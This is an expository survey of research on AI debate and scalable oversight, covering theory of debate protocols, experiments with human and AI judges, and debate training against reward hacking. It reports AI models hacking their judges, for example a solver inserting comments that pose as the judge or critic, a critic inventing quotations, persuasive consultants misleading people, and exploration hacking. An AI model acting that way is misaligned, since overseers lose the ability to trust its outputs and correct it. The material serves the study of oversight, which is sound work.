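Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge can settle everything that debate can efficiently decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. When the answer depends on every bit of the input, no debate can do much better, even if the judge picks bits at random. They give the example of a million-bit input, for which the judge reads about 20 bits however complex the problem. But the bound depends on the size of the judge's own check. If the check took a million cubed steps, the judge would still have to read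 only about 63 bits.

The measure leaves out the length of the transcript, which can be enormous, and how hard each query is for a person: a programmer could spend a day on one piece of code. It also doesn't address obfuscated arguments, because the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real Bob who doesn't know where the fault is cannot write down the 17 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries would still be enough when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge is a system whose workings the debaters cannot see.

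Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed the debaters' limits in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*, which is efficient for the honest debater as well as for the judge. A person has to answer only one question, but the debaters have to work through the whole argument. Li and colleagues note that the debaters' work still grows with the full number of end points. A computer could probably manage the 100,000 pieces of a five-level argument, provided that it could predict a programmer's verdict on each. Ten levels would produce ten billion pieces, and twenty levels would produce 10²⁰. Doubly-efficient debate therefore deals with flaws that are tedious to find, but not with arguments too large for the debaters.

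### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) no longer require Bob to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice must then pick a probability that she says is wrong, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

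Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true, which leaves the overall claim in serious doubt. To save it, Alice has to show that one of these estimates is too low. She can defend a sub-claim if she is honest and knows it is true, but if she doesn't know where the flaw is, she has no better estimate to offer.

This works only if small errors in Bob's estimates don't change the conclusion, a condition known as *stability*. If one of 100,000 pieces is faulty, each piece has a 99.999% chance of being sound. The verdict then depends on distinguishing 99.999% from 100%, and no debater can estimate probabilities that precisely. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small share of them. Bob's winning strategy may also depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes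 it harder to learn.

Li and colleagues remove these last two weaknesses with a simpler protocol, but keep the stability condition. Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says 66 out of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of picking a false report. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single false report could be enough to make a false claim appear true, and his chance may be as low as one in 50.

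Bob may therefore object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to individual errors, and if he is right she loses at once. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ (rho). In the simplest cases it is the number of random challenges Bob needs, on average, to hit a false sub-claim. It is about 4 for the argument from 66 papers and 50 for the argument from 50. Over d levels, Bob's chance of ending at a false end point is at least

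$$\rho^{-d}$$

With ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, even if the argument has 99 sub-claims at every level and therefore about 9.5 billion end points. About 3,000 repetitions, each needing a human judgement, would catch a false claim 95% of the time. That is still many judgements, though far fewer than checking every end point would take. A developer could instead run one debate and raise the penalty, as in Saunders's scheme against plagiarism, but this has the same drawbacks.

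For the program that must never charge twice, ρ is 10, because any one of the ten parts could make the claim false. Over five levels, Bob's guaranteed chance is again one in 100,000. If the rules require a lower ρ, Alice loses even when the program is sound, unless she finds another argument for it. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because an argument deserves suspicion if it depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails when any one judgement is wrong. That seems right for a survey of published papers, but less so for software, where one bad line can be enough to cause harm.

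They also prove that no protocol can avoid this if the debaters and the judge can consult human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Bob and the judge together then need on the order of $\rho^d$ answers, though in practice Bob would predict most of them instead of asking a person. A protocol could do better only if it used further knowledge of how people judge or exploited the limits on Alice's computing power.

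### When the judge's mistakes are predictable

The examples so far assume that the person judges every end point correctly. Suppose instead that the programmer is wrong about one piece in 1,000, and so misjudges 100 of the program's 100,000 pieces. If the program is sound and Bob cannot predict these mistakes, he wins one debate in 1,000 by luck. If he can predict them, he wins every time by leading the debate to a sound piece that the programmer will call faulty. A dishonest Alice can use the same knowledge to rest a false claim on a faulty piece that the programmer will accept. The programmer is 99.9% accurate whether or not the mistakes are predictable, but the debaters choose which piece the programmer sees.

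Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyse this problem, judge hacking, in debates that break a claim down level by level. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If three programmers vote on each piece and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about roughly three pieces in a million, so a program of 100,000 pieces will probably contain no misjudged piece for Bob to exploit. If all three make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help, and neither does adding more programmers who make those mistakes.

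Voudouris and colleagues therefore want tests of the worst case, in which a debater searches for the claims that judges get wrong. An experiment that assigns both sides fixed statements measures average accuracy and can miss the worst case. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. Debaters may find such weaknesses on their own, and Carro and colleagues cite a training experiment in which debaters learned to hack the judge.

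Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for debate rules that would partly withstand such errors. He places the human answers at the end points of a tree and assumes that people get a share ε (epsilon) of them wrong. Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment, since many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer. For the program, a researcher could plant faults and count how many the programmer missed. But much of a supervisor's job is making judgements such as whether a shop may fairly charge a customer an hour-old price, and nobody has an answer key for those.

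Judges may also have to rule on statements they don't fully understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate, over a proof thousands of pages long, that ends with a single inference about "free functors". A judge who doesn't know the term could still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. They expected this to make readers uneasy, and the unease seems justified. Saunders and others tried something similar in 2020, giving each judge only one step of an argument, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, report that verdicts on single steps varied widely and that the combined verdict was unreliable.

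### Checking without an opponent

Most users deal with only one AI system, with no second system to challenge it. Zhang and colleagues study when a person can safely accept the system's claim after asking for details and checking them. The method borrows from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. The person never sees how the system reached its answer, so the method doesn't need a faithful explanation. The claim must be definitely true or false, and the checks must have a known chance of exposing a false one.

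The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a conference organiser checks an AI-written schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If a bad schedule breaks 25 of 100 requirements, 11 random checks will expose it more than 95% of the time. If it breaks only one, the organiser would need 299 random checks for the same confidence, and would do better to go through the whole list once. Stability matters here for the same reason as in Li and colleagues' debates.

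People also make mistakes when they check. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks, a perfect schedule passes 11 checks about 80% of the time but passes all 100 only 13% of the time, unless the organiser looks again at the failures. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate which numbers of checks keep both error rates within chosen limits. The result depends on how reliably a person does each check, which they take as given.

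Some tasks are structured so that even one small error is easy to detect. With Freivalds' check, a person can test whether a large table of numbers is the product of two others by multiplying the tables by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results. If even one entry is wrong, each check detects the error at least half the time, so five checks have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five randomised checks of a product meet both error limits while direct multiplication with the same total effort does not, though they had to assume how demanding each task is.

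Chen and others (2026) keep the single prover but let a computer do the checking, with occasional questions to a person whose answers they treat as correct by definition. According to Li and colleagues, their protocols work when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the answers were wrong, or when the answers follow certain algebraic patterns. Human judgement is unlikely to follow such patterns, so the first condition is the practical one. When a conclusion is stable in this way, a random check has a reasonable chance of finding an error even without an opponent.

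Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model played the person, using two sets of very difficult exam questions. The answers the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would check the answers.

### From optimal play to trained debaters

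Most of these proofs compare strategies, but a developer still has to find the honest one by training. Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, then one starts lying again and wins. Developers can train debaters against earlier versions of themselves, but this doesn't always prevent the cycle.

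A model might also avoid trying certain arguments during training, so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes that it has been solved. The sketch also covers only settings where a few mistakes are acceptable and training continues during use, so that developers can correct errors as they appear. Stored prices might fit that description if the shop can refund customers, but a program that controls a medical device would not.

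Irving and colleagues think that above some threshold of judging ability, the strength of the models would be almost the only limit on debate. They don't know whether people meet that threshold. They suggest asking judges for their opinion after every statement. If the final statements still change which side a judge favours, the debate has stopped too early or the judge cannot follow it.

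## Experiments with human and AI judges

The proofs about debate assume a judge who gets small questions right. Experiments with real judges test how far that assumption holds. Nobody trained a model on the verdicts in the experiments described here, so the results show how help affects a judge's verdicts but not what an agent would learn from them.

### Critiques of summaries and code

The simplest kind of help is a list of flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One text is a story about a quiet king who does everything himself. Its last words reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the video game. Someone who had skimmed the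 story could easily miss this flaw, but could confirm it in seconds after reading the critique.

Evaluators found about 50% more flaws with the model's critiques than without them. The researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw, and evaluators with critiques found that flaw 50% more often. The critiques seem to have partly replaced the evaluators' own search. Assisted evaluators took about as many flaws from the critiques as unassisted evaluators found in total, which implies that they found only about half as many themselves.

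These figures count flaws and don't show whether evaluators accepted good summaries and rejected bad ones. The model also had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. They were also generally better at criticising their own summaries, although those summaries were harder to fault. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that, as models grow, their ability to name a flaw catches up with their ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones. They conclude that even large models may detect flaws that they don't state. The shop's agent might give its own change a low rating and still not write the sentence about old prices that the manager needs.

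In 2024, McAleese and others used critiques to find bugs in model-written code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal cite both studies in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but add that critics can invent problems. A programmer can often expose an invented bug by running the program, but the shop's manager can't do this and needs someone to answer the critic.

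### Texts the judge cannot see

Much of the early work on debate used QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The results depended heavily on whether the debaters could read text that the judge could not.

In Michael and colleagues' experiments, the judges, who could not read the story, did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and others (2024) got the same result with language models as debaters. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, report that non-expert human judges in Khan's experiments reached up to 88% accuracy. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that a more capable consultant made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong.

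This design favours debate because a judge choosing between two answers about an unseen story starts with about a 50% chance of being right, so even one genuine quotation is valuable. The debaters may only be finding evidence, and a search tool could do some of that work.

Debate helped much less when the judge could also see the material. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a passage. Elasky and colleagues class this as a study with a visible passage, while Carro and colleagues describe the access to information as incomplete. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters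 or was the same model as them.

A supervisor can be in either position. When an agent has read 400 files for a manager who has no time to open them, the text is in practice hidden from the manager. But the manager could open the twenty lines of code that store the prices and still not see what is wrong with them. The experiments with visible material are the relevant ones for that case.

### One critique may be enough

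Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see both the problem and the proposed solution. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few grids and applies it to a new one. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was right, and the researchers could check the verdict automatically.

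Unlike most earlier debaters, the critic was free to agree. The comparison was also fairer to consultancy than usual because it used *open consultancy*, in which the consultant defends its own solution instead of an assigned one.

Plain accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything, so the researchers used a measure called macro-F1. It gives one score for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones, and averages them. Each score is

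$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

If 80 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 80%. Its score for right solutions is 160/180, or 0.89. Its score for wrong solutions is 0 because it caught none, so the average of the two scores is 0.44.

By this measure, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The gain was 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. With two Qwen models it was 14.0 or 7.3 points, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. Debate brought no gain with a smaller pair of Qwen models or a pair of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as under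 consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It isn't enough that checking a solution is easier than finding one, since that was true of the models in all five pairings. The judge must also check what the critic says instead of just reporting it. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% under consultancy, but in only 16–31% after a critic had spoken.

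Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. The three successful pairings were also the most capable ones, and the researchers treat the conditions as a hypothesis that fits five cases.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that gained, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94–99% of the time. On the programming problems, a second consultant didn't provide the same benefit as the critic, so the gain came from independent criticism, not just from more text. The kind of task probably helps explain why one critique was enough. If a program is wrong, the critic can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can check that input immediately. In the theory of debate, long exchanges are meant for claims that can't be refuted so briefly.

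The judge's contribution was also modest. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's statement scored within three points of the critic, so a supervisor who adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Supervisors want a separate judge because they don't trust the critic, but nobody had given these critics a reason to mislead.

### People who start with a false belief

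A judge who gives the right answer after a debate may have known it beforehand, so Carro and colleagues first asked people what they believed. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and lab-grown embryo models.

Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly at or above the speed of sound. The researchers called those who chose the true statement *grounded* and the others *erroneous*, and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the aircraft example, according to one statement, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market; according to the other,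 it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to pick the second statement. Participants' general and specific beliefs did match about 67% of the time.

The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. About half of the participants had started with a false belief, so the experiment could detect both people the debate misled and people it corrected.

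In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate and then answered the same question again (p = .028, corrected for multiple comparisons). Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it.

After consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultant changed minds about equally often in each direction, with 16 of the 39 people who were initially wrong switching to the right answer and 18 of the 41 who were initially right switching to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, more than it did after debate.

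The headline gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, and the nine-point gap between their final accuracies could easily be chance in groups of this size. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion and gained 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. The average gain across all three groups is about ten points.

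The rules also handicapped the false side, which had to stay consistent with the false general statement. In one debate, the honest side cited Concorde's entry into commercial service in 1976, and its opponent had to argue that no aircraft could reliably fly at supersonic speed for commercial use. An agent trying to mislead would pick a falsehood that is easier to defend. Even with the false side handicapped, more than four in ten judges finished with the wrong answer.

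Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. Because this is close to 57.6%, Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

Voting produced the best results. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards. The majority answer went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Weighting therefore raised accuracy slightly both before and after the debate, but the gain from the debate was 19.4 points either way.

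Much of the advantage over single judges comes from combining votes. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Voting therefore strengthens the effect of a debate whether it has led most judges to the right answer or the wrong one. Letting people talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 63%.

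Among people who had read a debate, those who stated a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the others for closer review, though only about a quarter to a third of verdicts are likely to be that confident.

### The same debates with AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so a developer using debate at scale would want to rely on them. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge their debates and found no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance (p = .068), and did no better with debate than with consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

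The starting figures suggest that the stronger judges had little to learn from a debate, probably because many of the facts were in the models' training data. Debate did help Khan's AI judges, which could not have known what was in a hidden story. Carro and colleagues think the small models may be too weak to evaluate Opus 4.5's arguments, although they didn't directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debater.

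The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief, to imitate the human participants. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. It's hard to know what these numbers measure, because the models were told both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been playing its part well.

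When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged a debate and then discussed it as a panel, judges in the minority often gave in. Those who held the correct general belief abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those who held the false belief switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five different models, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied invented personalities, so the improvement may not come from the different models. A developer who plans to add judges by copying one model should still take the result from the single-model panels seriously, because the theory of judge hacking predicts it when judges share their mistakes.

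### When the adviser is wrong

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had already taken sides. They selected 68 people from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks do. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had sources to cite. Judges could ask questions, and a session took about 11 minutes.

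Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was larger for people with mainstream views, whose accuracy under consultancy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Sceptics improved with both methods and ended 4.7 points higher with debate. According to the paper's text, this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), but one caption gives a much smaller p-value.

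The consultant argued for the right answer in about half of the sessions, and the average hides how much that mattered. Adding up the sessions in which it was right and those in which it was wrong gives these figures:

| Help | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
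| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

Persuasive explanations moved people about as much when they were false as when they were true. They did the most damage to judges who had been right. When a wrong consultant contradicted these judges, only about half kept their answer, and the share was about 40% among those with mainstream views. The consultants relied mainly on conflicting evidence and hardly ever on emotional appeals, so watching for manipulative language would have revealed little.

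The table also shows that debate's advantage depends on how often the consultant is wrong. If judges reacted in the same way to a consultant who was right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than with debate. The two methods would do equally well if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. An experiment with a consultant who is wrong half the time therefore tests resistance to bad advice, and gives little evidence about whether debate would beat an ordinary, mostly reliable assistant. But judges would still approve most of the reliable assistant's wrong answers, which are the ones a supervisor is there to catch.

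Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates in the role of people with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a role. Carro and colleagues found no such advantage, and suggest that the outcome may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what the model already knows.

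### Deferring to a system that knows more

Two biases make it harder to judge a capable adviser. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the broader tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. Recchia and colleagues studied both with an AI system that gave its preferred answer and was right 75% of the time. They told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

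In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, questioned the AI system for as long as they liked, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the system.

Half of the participants first read the system's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This did not reliably improve their overall accuracy, but it made them follow the system less, and they were more accurate when it was wrong. That finding comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Kenton's AI judges showed a similar pattern. Debate helped them when the supervised model was wrong but hindered them somewhat when it was right.

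In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the system's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the system later switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, participants noticed that it contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from different replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a system that is consistently wrong or skilled at deceiving.

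In the second study, people had more time and a way to check facts. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They gave an initial estimate, saw the AI system's answer and reasoning, did their research, and answered again. Half of the freelancers also received suggested research questions, written by the same system, for testing its answer.

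The suggested questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert anywhere useful, so better questions might help. More troublingly, participants became more confident in the system's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who were paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirming any part of the system's reasoning made participants trust its conclusion more.

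The shop's manager could easily do the same. A search would confirm that storing calculated values is a standard way to speed up a page and that a four-second wait loses customers. Both facts support the agent but have nothing to do with customers paying old prices.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as those who had seen one, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. The group is too small for a firm comparison, but the AI system's explanations may have added nothing to what people could find out for themselves. Developers could also test whether judges do better if they form an opinion before learning which answer the agent prefers, although a judge who can guess that answer may be biased anyway.

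Research on other kinds of AI assistance supports the same conclusion. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others (2024), in which people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were largest in decision-making tasks, and when the AI system was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the system alone. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and others (2022), people who consulted a model did better than both the model alone and unaided people. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions, they found that participants did better when they exchanged no more than one message with the model. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model can answer every question the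 person can.

### What the judges were missing

Several of these results conflict less than they seem to, because the judges were missing different things. Khan's judges had not read the story, Rahman's had not read the scientific papers, and Carro's human judges knew little about mirror life or exascale computing, so the debaters could supply facts they lacked. The stronger AI judges in Carro's experiment probably knew most of the facts already and so had less to gain. Elasky's judges had all the material but could not always find the fault in it, and they improved only when the critic could find it. This account leaves some things unexplained, such as why GPT-5.2 improved on the same debates that may have misled Claude Sonnet 4.

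On this reading, a debate could help the shop's manager a good deal with the old prices, because the manager lacks a fact and would understand it at once. It would help less with a fault that only a programmer could recognise. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the content was unfamiliar, and that they did not require many steps of reasoning, whereas an agent's work on a large program usually does.

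Most of the experiments also assigned the answers to be defended. A model told to argue that supersonic airliners were never viable may argue weakly because its developers trained it to be truthful. An agent defending its own work chose the answer itself, has a record of how it got there, and may share the judge's mistaken view of the task. Open consultancy and Elasky's proposer come closer to this, but they still deal with one problem and one solution at a time. None of the judges had to evaluate several hours of an agent's work, where a flaw might be in a step nobody thought to debate.

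Finally, these debaters and consultants were told to persuade, but they mostly had no practice on the judges they faced. Wen and colleagues' model had a form of practice, and its evaluators made more mistakes afterwards. A judge who is right 70% of the time against an unpractised debater may do much worse against one that has learned which mistakes the judge tends to make.

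## Experiments that train models to criticise and report

When a developer uses debate to train a model, the judge's verdict is the reward, so the model repeatedly practises on the same judge. It may become right more often, or it may learn what misleads that judge. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique could be enough to help an AI judge, but they did not study how useful such critiques are in training.

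Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported early and fairly encouraging results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates about short stories that only the debaters could read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts. During training, the model's win rate against versions of itself from other stages rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often. Training the same model as a consultant also made it more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

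After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted fewer, and 98% of the quotations in the consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. But Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that debaters won by refuting each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from giving the judge evidence for both sides.

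The researchers also told each debater which answer to defend, so they could not test whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself. Developers need to know whether it does, because users will normally see the answer without the debate.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human evaluators. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, in the role of Alice, solved competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and Alice started slightly below that but soon overtook it. The judge voted eight times on whether each of Alice's final answers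 was right, and her reward was the share of votes in her favour.

In the baseline, the judge read only Alice's solution. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique before the judge voted and earned the share of votes that Alice lost. The researchers used the right answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run where they trained Alice directly on the answer key. That run gave a rough upper limit on what a judge's rewards could achieve.

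They detected hacking by tracking how closely the judge's verdicts followed the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = (p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}})\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{a(1-a)}}$$

Here $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of Alice's right and wrong answers that the judge approves, $q$ is the share of her answers that are right, and $a$ is the share of her answers that the judge approves. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In an invented example, Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge approves 60 of her right answers and 10 of her wrong ones, so the coefficient is 0.52. If Alice then learns to write more convincingly without solving any more problems, the judge might approve 68 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Her approval rate rises from 70% to 93%, but the coefficient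 falls to 0.25.

Something like this happened in the baseline. Alice's reward kept rising while the coefficient fell, and her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. With the answer key, it reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key.

Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not fall afterwards. They could locate the baseline's peak only because they had an answer key. A developer without one would not know when to stop and could easily train past the peak.

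The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. To keep the two-player game stable, they also cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of the training data in each step went to Alice's solutions. A model that changes more slowly will probably take longer to hack its judge, so slower training may explain part of the result.

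The slower learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In another experiment, the researchers handicapped the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fifty words. Alice's accuracy then held up better with a critic than without one, and better still when she could also reply to the critic. With a reply, she did nearly as well under the handicapped judge as she had under the ordinary judge with a critique alone. The versions with and without her reply both had two players, so the slower learning rate does not easily account for the difference between them.

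In the baseline, Alice used crude tricks, inserting comments that posed as the judge's or Bob's. She did this in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%. The judge began to repeat her steps instead of checking them, and its written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

A trick of this kind is easy to learn because it works on any problem. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems, while the baseline lost less of its ability to get high ratings from the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few tasks with a judge that has such weaknesses could affect how a model behaves on many others.

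### What the critic learns

Bob learned some useful habits, such as pointing out steps that Alice had skipped. He also quibbled about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told him to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he earned reward only for votes against Alice. He ended up behaving as he did when told to attack. With the handicapped judge, he mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and writing in capitals.

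In early trials with no limit on length, Bob won on almost every problem by writing far more, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way. A drawback of the limit is that Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

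In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in the trials without a limit. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whatever the truth is. Since the developer keeps only Alice's first answer, they don't mind if Bob lies as long as her answers improve. This is reasonable for training, but the shop's manager, who needs to read a critique before approving the stored prices, should not rely on a critic trained this way.

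Wells and others (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, similarly found that their model's solutions to mathematics problems became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with baseless attacks, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first and condemned it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

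A solver can improve even as its judge gets worse, because training compares the solver's attempts at the same problem with one another. If the judge approves 20% of the right solutions and only 5% of the wrong ones, right solutions still get more reward on average. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells's model could already solve most of the problems before training, and think this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting how much it could reason. Kenton's team considers its own harder problems a more realistic test.

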